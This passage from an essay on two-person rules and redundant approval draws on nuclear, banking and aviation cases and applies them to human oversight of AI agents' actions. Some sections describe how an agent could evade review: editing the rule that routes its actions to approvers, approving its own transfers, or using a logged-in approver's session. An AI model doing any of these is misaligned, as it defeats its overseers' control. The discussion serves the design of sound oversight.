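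Whether the second veto is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad. Over a million actions, a second independent approver would stop 90 more of the 1,000 bad ones and block about 47,500 more of the good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 530 times the harm of wrongly refusing a good one. A $40 million transfer to a thief easily exceeds that ratio, since the bank can usually send a wrongly held genuine payment later the same day, but deleting a file that anyone can restore from a backup does not.

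In an emergency, blocking a decision can do as much harm as making a wrong one. Suppose captains facing smoke in the cabin choose correctly in 900 cases out of 1,000, and a copilot with a veto would stop 90 of the 100 wrong decisions but also block 45 of the 900 right ones. All 135 blocked decisions would leave the aircraft in the air with smoke in the cabin. The veto reduces total harm only if each delay does less than two-thirds of the harm of a wrong decision. If the delay would be fatal, stopping a wrong decision gains nothing. Giving the captain the final say avoids the delay, and the copilot can still object out loud.

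### Collusion

These calculations apply to honest mistakes. If two people agree to steal, both see the theft and let it through. An r that comes from ordinary mistakes therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of fraud, because two clerks who never make the same typing error may still be relatives who are willing to collude.

Mistakes and conspiracies also need different remedies. Giving approvers separate sources of information helps them catch mistakes but does nothing about a conspiracy. Random pairing and mandatory leave make conspiracies harder to keep up but catch few typing errors. The two aims sometimes conflict, because a pair who have worked together for years may notice each other's slips quickly but also trust each other enough to steal together.

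A two-person rule is strongest against a lone insider. The political scientist Scott Sagan and Matthew Bunn of Harvard found that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford. But if any two approvers are enough, the rule becomes easier to defeat as the pool of approvers grows. Five approvers can form 10 pairs, while 20 can form 190. A bank that authorizes more people to shorten its queues also gives a dishonest employee more possible accomplices.

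### Sagan's case against redundancy, and the replies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

One reason a second safeguard may not help is that it can fail from the same cause as the first. Added guards may share the weaknesses of those already there, and one of them may be working for the attackers. More generally, a backup can introduce a new danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they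 lower the risk of losing every engine. Boeing has made a similar argument, with much lower probabilities, for putting two engines on the 777.

People also rely on each other, which Sagan called social shirking. An approver who knows that someone else will check a payment may check it less carefully. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) applies this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers might have caught the fault. We can't tell from this case whether that is true, because the reviewers may all have worked from the same mistaken drawings.

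Sagan's third reason, overcompensation, is that people take greater risks when they believe a backup will protect them. Downer sees a similar effect in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters were troublesome, but each had a second seal behind it, and no failure had yet breached both. In the same way, a manager might let a doubtful payment through because someone at the release desk will see it next.

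Replying in the same journal, Bunn (2004) accepted in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that extra guards affect how the others behave, but argued that the result depends heavily on numbers nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two together are 84% effective, three are 83%, five are 56% and six are useless. Bunn changed only one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Two guards are then 87% effective and five are 92%, and effectiveness declines only slowly as more are added. With a 5% reduction, five guards are more than 99% effective.

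A second guard helps under all of these assumptions, including Sagan's. On Sagan's numbers, problems begin with the third guard. This gives some support to a rule that requires exactly two people, but less to a company's practice of adding another signature after every mistake.

Bunn also pointed out that adding people can make new safeguards possible. A small force may have too few guards for a two-person rule, and one traitor among five defenders matters far more than one among 20. He proposed measuring such effects in mock attacks, but conceded that guards probably shirk less when they know they are being tested.

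Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled shirking formally. Each checker weighs the effort of checking against a punishment that falls on the whole team if an error gets through. Adding checkers makes each person's effort matter less, so everyone checks less carefully. Whether the team gets better or worse depends on how much extra effort a checker needs to keep lowering their miss rate. In the borderline case, each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort. A checker who would miss 1% of errors alone then relaxes when given a partner, until each misses 10% and together they still miss 1%. The second checker reduces the number of errors that get through if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and increases it if each takes less.

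*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a simulation built from Sagan's three hypotheses, and the results supported two of them. In the model, common causes could make added guards counterproductive and shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not produce a backfire. Like Cheng's equations, the simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and does not test how real guards behave.

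Sagan's argument still holds as a warning after the replies, but not as a general case against a second person. Sagan did not recommend against adding guards, and Downer criticizes how engineers calculate the benefits of redundancy but still considers it indispensable.

### Two hundred actions an hour

Suppose an AI agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a careful review takes one minute. One approver can review 60 of them, or 30%. Requiring two people to approve each action doubles the labor without raising that share, because the second approver reviews the same 60.

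If an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and an approver takes a minute to review each one, 140 actions are left unreviewed every hour. If they wait for approval, the queue reaches 1,120 after an eight-hour day and the agent is idle most of the time. If they go ahead without approval, nobody has checked them. An approver who tries to keep up has 18 seconds for each action, which is too short for the one-minute review.

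Suppose that an approver with a full minute misses 10% of bad actions, a round number for illustration and not a measured rate, and that approvers err independently. The arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Minutes of labor per hour | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| One approver examines 60 actions | 60 | 27% |
| Two approvers examine the same 60 | 120 | 30% |
| Two approvers examine 60 different actions each | 120 | 54% |
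| One approver examines each of the 200 | 200 | 90% |
| Two approvers examine each of the 200 | 400 | 99% |
| One approver examines a random 20 | 20 | 9% |
| Two approvers examine 10 reserved actions | 20 | 79% |

When reviewers are scarce, their time is far more useful on an action nobody has examined than on one a colleague has already checked. Reviewing every action works, but it takes four people working without a break, or seven if each action needs two approvals. It also leads to more refusals. If nearly all 200 actions are good, single approval wrongly blocks about 10 an hour and double approval about 20.

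Random sampling looks poor in the table because it misses most one-off mistakes, but it does much better against mistakes that recur. If an agent makes the same error 20 times, reviewing a random tenth of its actions has about an 85% chance of catching it at least once. Sampling therefore suits actions that the company can undo after discovering a pattern, but not a single irreversible payment.

Reserving a few actions for approval makes the best use of labor, assuming something sorts the actions first. The 79% in the table is based on the sorter sending 80% of the bad actions to the approvers. If it sent only half, the approvers could catch at most half, however many of them signed. A company could reserve the irreversible actions and sample the rest to find out what the sorter is missing.

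The sorting rule then becomes as important as the approvers. An agent that could edit it could exempt its own actions from review.

### Who can make the action happen?

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for finding gaps like this, called authority decomposition. The method separates nine kinds of power that words like "authorized" tend to blur, including the power to propose an action, approve it, command it, veto it, change the rules and control the record of what happened. Wu, Wang and Zhang work for a Chinese security company, and one of their cases is the company's own protocol.

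The method starts from one specific action, such as posting a transfer to a ledger. An analyst groups people, software and passwords into "trust domains", putting anything under the same effective control, for example through a shared administrator, in one domain. The analyst then lists every route by which the action could happen, including software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides, and works out which domains each route needs. The smallest groups of domains that can complete a route have the real authority over the action.

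One example in the paper is a device that signs digital documents. Normally, one domain issues the command and another accepts it, so neither can sign alone. But an administrator can install maintenance software that signs without either domain, so the two-party rule applies only to ordinary users. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties has the same weakness if one person can change the list of who may do what.

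Counting approvers can mislead in the same way. Wu and colleagues consider a payment that needs approval from two of three people. If one office can reset all three approvers' passwords, anyone who controls that office can supply both approvals, even though three people appear to be checking each other.

Their test for a "self-authorizing executor" is whether the domains needed to authorize an action are also enough to carry it out. They apply it to two versions of an AI agent that transfers money. Both versions would look the same in a diagram, with an agent, a policy service, a gateway and a connection to the ledger. In one, a single domain controls all four parts, so the agent's side can approve its own transfer and post it. In the other, a separate domain controls the final gateway, its rules and its updates, and no transfer goes through without that domain's decision.

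Wu and colleagues judge whether a veto is independent of the agent's side by checking whether that side could change the veto's rules, supply everything the rules require for approval, switch the veto off or bypass it. A gateway that approves any payment with a valid invoice number fails the second test if the agent supplies the invoice numbers.

Wu and colleagues' method counts a person's free decision as a separate contribution even if that person knows only what the agent has told them, so it would treat a deceived approver as independent. They acknowledge that the method doesn't rule out collusion or common causes of failure. Their cases are also models, not studies of working systems. The method can establish that an action needs a human decision, and the joint-miss formula helps estimate how much that decision reduces error.

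### Five conditions for a real check

A second approver is a real check only if they are independent, have their own information and enough time, can refuse, and are personally answerable. A signature is not evidence that any of these conditions was met.

A check is independent when each approver reaches a conclusion before learning the other's. Organizations can require this and still rarely get it. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes a study of hospitals that required two nurses to check certain drugs. The nurses complied more than 90% of the time, but their checks were independent in only 1% of administrations. The researchers found no significant association between the mandatory double checks and medication errors.

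Approvers also need information that does not come from the requester. An airline dispatcher, for example, follows the weather independently of the captain. Someone approving an agent's payment could look up the supplier in the company's own records instead of reading the agent's summary. The action they approve must also be the one the system carries out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, warn that an approval may cover an earlier version of something the agent has since changed. They propose tying each approval to one exact action and letting the system use it only once. In each of 100 trials of a prototype, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval produced exactly one transfer.

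Giving the approver enough time means making the agent wait. This is hard to sustain when the wait holds up useful work. Norman observes that the most dedicated employees are the ones who defeat safeguards that get in their way, for instance by propping open locked doors with wastebaskets. Approvers are more likely to get enough time if the company requires approval for only a few actions.

An approver's refusal must block every route to the action, including the administrator's, and the approver must be able to refuse without damaging their career. Even a good approver will wrongly refuse some good actions, perhaps the 5% in the example above. If a company punishes each of those refusals, its approvers will soon stop refusing anything.

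Cheng's model suggests why answerability should be personal. When a punishment falls on the whole team, each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. A company can weaken that incentive by recording who approved what and testing each approver separately with planted errors. But answerability can't make up for the other conditions. An approver who had 18 seconds and only the agent's summary had little chance of stopping a bad payment, even if they can be blamed for it.

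## Case reports from nuclear forces and banks

A second approval can fail because the approver isn't independent, has no separate information, is short of time, can't refuse or won't have to answer for the result. All of these have happened in nuclear forces and banks. Official inquiries, prosecutions and court judgments document five of the best-known cases well. A sixth, in which a Soviet naval officer reportedly prevented a nuclear launch, is known mostly from recollections recorded decades later.

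### Armed missiles on a routine flight

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, carrying nuclear warheads that nobody involved knew about. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads at Minot. This flight was supposed to carry 12 unarmed missiles, six under each wing on a mount called a pylon, but six of the missiles still had their warheads.

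The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, traced the mistake to paperwork in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Staff at Minot had decided to send a different pylon from the one first scheduled, because some of its parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used each day, which still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still contained their warheads.

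Four groups should then have caught the error: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft, the crew chief who accepted them and the aircrew. Each had to verify what was inside the missiles, since armed and unarmed missiles look the same from a distance. None did so properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to be the unarmed one. The bomber flew to Barksdale, where the missiles sat on the ramp for nine hours until a crew came to unload them, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

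If each of the four groups had independently missed armed missiles one time in ten, all four would have missed them only once in 10,000 flights. But they all believed the missiles were unarmed, so each had the same reason to think the check was a formality. The two-person rule didn't help, because whole crews made the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board found that the checks had been weakening for years. Crews were supposed to finish verifying the weapons in the storage building, which should take about 45 minutes, before doing anything else. To save time, they had started hitching up the trailer during the check. Some crew members didn't think that "verify" meant they had to look at the missile. Minot had once marked unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper.

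Personal accountability had weakened too. Crews used to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, but the Air Force had dropped this practice, though it still used it for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors noticed none of these changes.

The board recommended bringing back the signatures, storing armed and unarmed missiles in separate buildings, and requiring the base's wing commander to approve any movement out of the storage area. It warned that new procedures alone could not rule out another incident. The Air Force dismissed officers and overhauled its training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. After this flight and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed a Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management. In 2008 it found a serious loss of expertise and discipline across the Air Force's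 nuclear work.

### What happened aboard B-59

Unlike the four groups at Minot, an officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 is famous for supposedly objecting. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers were trying to force B-59 to the surface with practice depth charges, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual telling, a launch needed the consent of three senior officers, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused when the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats this account while calling its details controversial.

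Vadim Orlov, the best-known witness, described a less formal process and mentioned no vote or veto. He led the submarine's radio intercept team, and the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* translates his account from a Russian book. In his account, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting. Savitsky, who couldn't reach headquarters, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then controlled his anger and, after "consulting with" Arkhipov and the political officer, decided to surface.

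Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the brigade, gives one in a posting by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. He says an American aircraft flew low over B-59, firing its guns and dazzling the men on the conning tower. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

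Ketov was not aboard B-59. Two of its officers later told much the same story as Ketov, but they hadn't witnessed the exchange on the tower either. Arkhipov had witnessed it. In a 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he described the aircraft, searchlights and gunfire, and said that a captain in that position could have dived on instinct and taken the gunfire for war. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear launch, or that he himself had stopped one.

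The evidence for a three-officer rule is weaker still. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that a security officer on a sister submarine, B-130, warned the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. In a 2010 Arms Control Wonk blog post, *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov*, the arms control expert Michael Krepon describes the vote as a private pact among three officers who could not reach Moscow. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and none cites a written rule that gave Arkhipov a veto.

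Some people doubt that Savitsky ever gave the order. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given it, although one of them, Ketov, said ten years later that Savitsky had. The historian Sergey Radchenko points out in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that the story depends on oral testimony and that documents Russia declassified in 2022 don't mention it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a historian who considers the chance that Savitsky would have started a nuclear war "exceedingly small".

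There is good evidence that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo and surfaced under harassment, and fair evidence that Savitsky briefly called for the torpedo. The evidence that a formal rule let Arkhipov block him is poor. If Ketov's version is right, Arkhipov mattered because he met two of the conditions for a real check: he had his own information, since he could see the signal lamp when the captain couldn't, and he was senior enough to refuse. But the submarine had no contact with headquarters and almost no time. No reform is known to have followed. The commanders left the incident out of their draft report in December 1962 and kept it quiet for decades.

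### Barings and the trader who settled his own trades

Barings, a British merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed in February 1995 because of one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson. He was supposed to make low-risk profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. He also ran the settlement office, which paid for and recorded the trades.

Those two jobs should check each other. A settlement clerk compares the exchange's statement with the trader's records, so an unreported loss shows up as a mismatch. In Singapore the clerks worked for Leeson. He booked losing trades to an account numbered 88888, told staff to make entries that hid its month-end balance, and had a consultant change the software so that most reports to London left out the account.

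The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, traced how the hidden losses grew:

| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| February 27, 1995 | £827 million |

Barings believed Leeson had made a profit of about £28 million in 1994, when he had lost £185 million. After an earthquake struck Kobe in January 1995, Japanese shares fell and he bet heavily that they would recover. The exchange demanded cash to cover his positions, and Barings sent its Singapore office £742 million in all without establishing what it was for.

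The bank's internal auditors warned in October 1994 that Leeson could override the controls because he managed both trading and settlement, and they recommended taking the settlement work away from him. Local management agreed but changed nothing. The missing condition was independence, since no second person had to check what Leeson did with the accounts.

The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison. In 1998, after Barings and several other large losses, the Basel Committee issued principles on internal control that give responsibility for both trading and settlement as an example of conflicting duties.

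### Société Générale and the explained alerts

The French bank Société Générale separated trading from settlement, and it had control staff who questioned odd transactions. Jérôme Kerviel had worked among those staff before he became a trader, so he knew what they looked for. From 2005 he placed large bets on share prices and offset them in the bank's systems with fictitious trades, which made the risk look small. He would cancel a fictitious trade before anyone was due to confirm it with the other party, and then enter a new one.

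The bank's own inspectors reported in May 2008 that these entries had set off more than 70 alerts over about a year and a half. Control staff generally followed their procedures by asking Kerviel about the anomaly. He would say that he had made an input error or name a different counterparty, and he sometimes supported this with a forged email. The staff then corrected the entry and closed the query. When the exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading in November 2007, the bank included his explanations in its reply.

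The control staff were separate from Kerviel and could have rejected his answers, but they relied on him for their information. His managers provided little oversight, since his desk had no permanent head for part of 2007. He also took hardly any leave that year, so nobody else had to run his trades.

Société Générale caught Kerviel by checking his story with another bank. In January 2008 a calculation of Société Générale's capital needs turned up an implausibly large exposure to a small broker. Kerviel said the real counterparty was a major bank. Société Générale contacted that bank, which did not recognize the trades. By then his hidden position was about €50 billion, more than Société Générale's market value. Société Générale sold the position over three days in a falling market, for a net loss of €4.9 billion.

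France's banking regulator fined Société Générale €4 million for weak controls, and the bank tightened its monitoring of cancelled trades and of the total size of traders' positions. A criminal court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay all of the bank's loss. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the sum to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed so much to the loss.

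### Bangladesh Bank and the borrowed log-ins

Kerviel had to persuade people to accept his explanations, and criminals who fake a video call have to deceive an approver. The thieves who stole from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 did not have to convince any approver.

Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them with instructions sent over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. SWIFT's software can enforce dual control over these messages. The intruders, whom US prosecutors later linked to North Korea, had spent months inside the bank's network and obtained log-ins with the authority to create, approve and send messages, so the software treated their payments as properly authorized.

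On the evening of Thursday, February 4, after staff had gone home, they sent 35 orders for a total of $951 million. The New York Fed at first rejected them because details were missing. The thieves filled in the details and sent the orders again, and five went through:

- $81 million, in four payments, went to accounts under false names at a bank branch in Manila.
- $20 million went to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. A bank along the way queried a misspelling of "foundation", and Bangladesh Bank got the money back.

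The New York Fed held the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, partly by luck. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" also appeared on an American sanctions list in connection with an unrelated company.

The thieves had also interfered with the next-day reconciliation that should reveal a theft. Their malware deleted records of the payments and stopped the printer that produced paper confirmations. Friday was the start of the weekend in Bangladesh, and staff assumed the printer had an ordinary fault. When they got it working on Saturday, the New York Fed was closed, and Monday was a holiday in Manila. People there withdrew much of the money on Tuesday, after Bangladesh Bank had asked the branch to stop the payments. Philippine authorities returned about $15 million later that year.

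No approver took part, so every condition for a real check was missing. The rule required two authorized users, but the software could only confirm that someone had used their log-ins. SWIFT responded with mandatory security controls for its customers, including stronger log-in checks, and the New York Fed set up a 24-hour emergency line. The most effective checks came from outside the system the thieves controlled. Somebody at a bank read the payee's name, and at the New York Fed a word happened to match a list.

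### Three approvals for Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, and nobody had stolen a password or lied.

Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 judgment in the federal district court in New York explains how the error happened. Because of a quirk in Citibank's loan software, the simplest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The user had to enter that account's number in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor in India filled in only the first. A colleague there checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave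 final approval. All three believed the "principal" field was enough.

Citibank called this "six-eye" approval, but all three approvers relied on the same screen. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but didn't give the amount, and the approvers were expecting interest to go out. A fourth person with the same understanding of the fields would have approved the payment too, while someone who knew nothing about the software would have stopped it if they had seen $900 million instead of $7.8 million. The approvers were able to refuse and their names were on the record, but they had no information apart from the display that had misled them.

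Staff found the mistake the next morning, when they reconciled the accounts. By then Citibank had to rely on the lenders to return the money voluntarily. According to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, some returned about $385 million, but others kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it under a New York doctrine that lets creditors keep money they are owed if they received it without knowing it was sent in error.

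The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). The lenders should have suspected a mistake, partly because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). A company that close to insolvency was unlikely to repay a loan early and in full.

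Since then, loan contracts have commonly required the return of mistaken payments. This makes errors easier to reverse but doesn't improve how payments are approved. In October 2020, a US regulator fined Citibank $400 million for wider and older weaknesses in its risk management and controls.

### Would one more approver have helped?

The four bank cases represent different types of failure, and only one of them calls for an additional person.

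| Type of failure | Case | Effect of one more approver of the same kind | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties never separated | Barings | Large, if the person did not report to Leeson | Someone else running settlement |
| Approvers satisfied by plausible explanations | Société Générale | Small, since Kerviel would have answered that person too | Asking the counterparty |
| Software impersonating the approvers | Bangladesh Bank | None, if the thieves could steal another log-in | Confirmation through a separate channel |
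| Approvers sharing one misleading display | Citibank | Small, since three had already agreed | Comparing the total with the intended payment |

The Minot flight is the case most like Citibank's mistake. The crews shared an assumption rather than a screen, but the effect was the same, and the remedy was to look at the missiles themselves. In every case except Barings, the useful check was to get a fact from a source that the first person or the intruder did not control.

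An AI agent can create all four problems without any intent to deceive. A company that lets an agent change its systems and write the only report on whether the changes worked is like a bank that lets a trader settle his own trades. A reviewer who asks the agent about an odd action and accepts a fluent answer is in the same position as Société Générale's control staff, except that the agent can answer every query within seconds. If the agent runs on an approver's computer while the approver is logged in, it may be able to give the approval itself. Two managers who read the same summary written by the agent are relying on a single source, like two people looking at one display.

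### The cases nobody wrote up

Frauds that a control blocked or deterred rarely leave a record, so these disasters don't show that second approvals usually fail. Even the 30 orders that the New York Fed held became public mainly because the thieves succeeded with others.

Mistaken payments are hard to count too. Dickinson Law counts five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that became public between 2014 and 2022. Fedwire alone carries roughly 200 million payments a year, so errors that large appear to be very rare. But nobody outside the banks knows how many more the recipients quietly sent back, or how many a second approver caught before the money left.

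The same gap makes it hard to decide how harshly to judge the people involved. Société Générale's control staff were handling queries about many traders, and most of the explanations they heard were presumably true, so the more than 70 alerts about Kerviel may have stood out less at the time than they do in hindsight. If 99 out of 100 odd entries are typing errors, a clerk who accepts that explanation is right 99 times and learns to keep accepting it. To tell whether the staff were careless or just unlucky, one would need to know how many honest traders set off as many alerts, but the inquiry focused on Kerviel.

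Crews at Minot had probably skipped the same checks on earlier flights, but the missiles on those flights really were unarmed, so no inquiry followed. Successful refusals are even harder to study. B-59 is the only one of these six cases in which an approver may have prevented the disaster outright, and it has the weakest evidence, because the torpedo was never fired and the men who knew about it had strong reasons to keep quiet.

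## Accident reports from airline cockpits

Airline accidents leave much better evidence than the events aboard B-59 did. Investigators can usually recover recordings of the cockpit conversation and the aircraft's movements, and match them second by second.

### Tenerife and the flight engineer's question

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s, one flown by KLM and the other by Pan Am, collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Both aircraft had been diverted to Tenerife after a bomb exploded at a nearby airport. Parked airliners blocked the taxiway, so controllers sent both 747s along the runway. The KLM crew reached the far end, turned around and prepared to take off while the Pan Am aircraft, hidden by low cloud, was still coming toward them.

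According to the transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM copilot had already corrected the captain once, pointing out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. While the copilot was still reading the route back, the captain released the brakes. The copilot ended with "we're now at takeoff", which the controller apparently took to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. The controller told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other.

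The flight engineer then heard the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear. About 21 seconds after the brakes came off, he asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and nobody objected again. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

The Spanish *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) includes that answer in the fundamental cause, along with the captain's decision to take off without clearance. Dutch investigators put more weight on the ambiguous radio messages. The Spanish investigators could only guess why the copilot and engineer fell silent, because everyone on the KLM aircraft died. They suggested that the captain, a senior instructor at the airline, had such prestige that his colleagues could hardly imagine him making so large an error.

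The engineer had noticed information that the captain had missed, but he had no power to stop the takeoff. A crew can easily abandon a takeoff in its first few seconds, so a rule that let any crew member stop it then would have done little harm. Stopping late in the takeoff run is dangerous, so one person has to decide.

### Crew resource management

The Spanish report's three recommendations concerned radio language and exact compliance with clearances, not how crews talk to each other. Pressure to change how crews talk grew after December 1978, when a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. His crew had mentioned the fuel but never pressed him to act on it, and ten people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, urged the FAA to promote training that would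 make captains consult their crews more and make other crew members more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started a training program in 1981. The FAA has required such training for airline pilots since 1998.

Crew resource management, as the training became known, leaves the final decision to the captain but requires everyone else to speak up. Copilots learn to state a concern, propose a remedy and ask for a decision, using more direct language if the captain doesn't respond. Captains learn to invite objections before deciding. Many airlines also teach a narrow exception for incapacity, in which the other pilot takes over if the pilot at the controls twice fails to respond sensibly.

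A 1994 NTSB study examined 37 major American accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, although captains and copilots usually take turns. This fits the idea that copilots find it harder to correct captains than the reverse, though captains may also take the controls more often on difficult flights.

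There is good evidence that the training changes behavior. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and worked together better afterwards, though the teamwork was mostly measured in simulators. O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a smaller one on knowledge.

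Evidence that crew resource management training prevents accidents is much weaker. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm argued in 1999 that accident rates could never settle the question, because accidents are so rare and training programs so varied. Airlines have become far safer since 1981, but in that time they also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and automatic warnings of high ground.

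### Flight 1549 and the cost of 35 seconds

Crew resource management works best when there is time to talk. On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew had about three and a half minutes left in the air. Captain Chesley Sullenberger decided he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

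The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* describes simulator trials of the alternative. Pilots who already knew what would happen turned toward an airport as soon as the engines failed. Of 15 usable attempts, eight ended in a successful landing:

| Runway | Attempts with an immediate turn | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

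Investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognize the failure and decide what to do. The pilot headed for runway 13 and didn't make it. One failed run is weak evidence, since two of the seven immediate turns toward the same runway had also failed. But the delay could only have made a landing harder, because the aircraft was losing height without its engines and had been heading away from the airport.

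These trials show why a decision should not be judged by what was possible with perfect foresight. Even pilots who knew about the failure in advance reached a runway only about half the time. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short over the city he would have nowhere else to land. The river was a worse place to land but left more room for error.

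Sullenberger and his copilot, Jeffrey Skiles, worked as a team. Skiles had just finished training on the aircraft and found the right checklist at once, and the two briefly discussed returning to LaGuardia. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB credited their teamwork as well as the decision to ditch. But having anyone review that decision would have used up the time needed to carry it out.

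The people who had prepared for such an emergency had assumed much better conditions. Airbus had designed the checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet. The crew never got much above 3,000 feet and completed only part of the checklist's first section. The engineers who certified the A320 for ditching had assumed a very shallow descent onto the water. In 12 usable simulator attempts, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique, managed a descent that shallow. On the real flight, the computers that keep the plane within its flight envelope weakened Sullenberger's nose-up commands in the last few seconds.

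### Überlingen and the order to climb

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An automatic collision-avoidance system had given each crew a correct instruction, but the Tupolev's captain followed an air traffic controller who told him to do the opposite.

The system, known as TCAS, detects nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If a collision looks likely, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The timings below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

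| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend, and its captain orders a descent |
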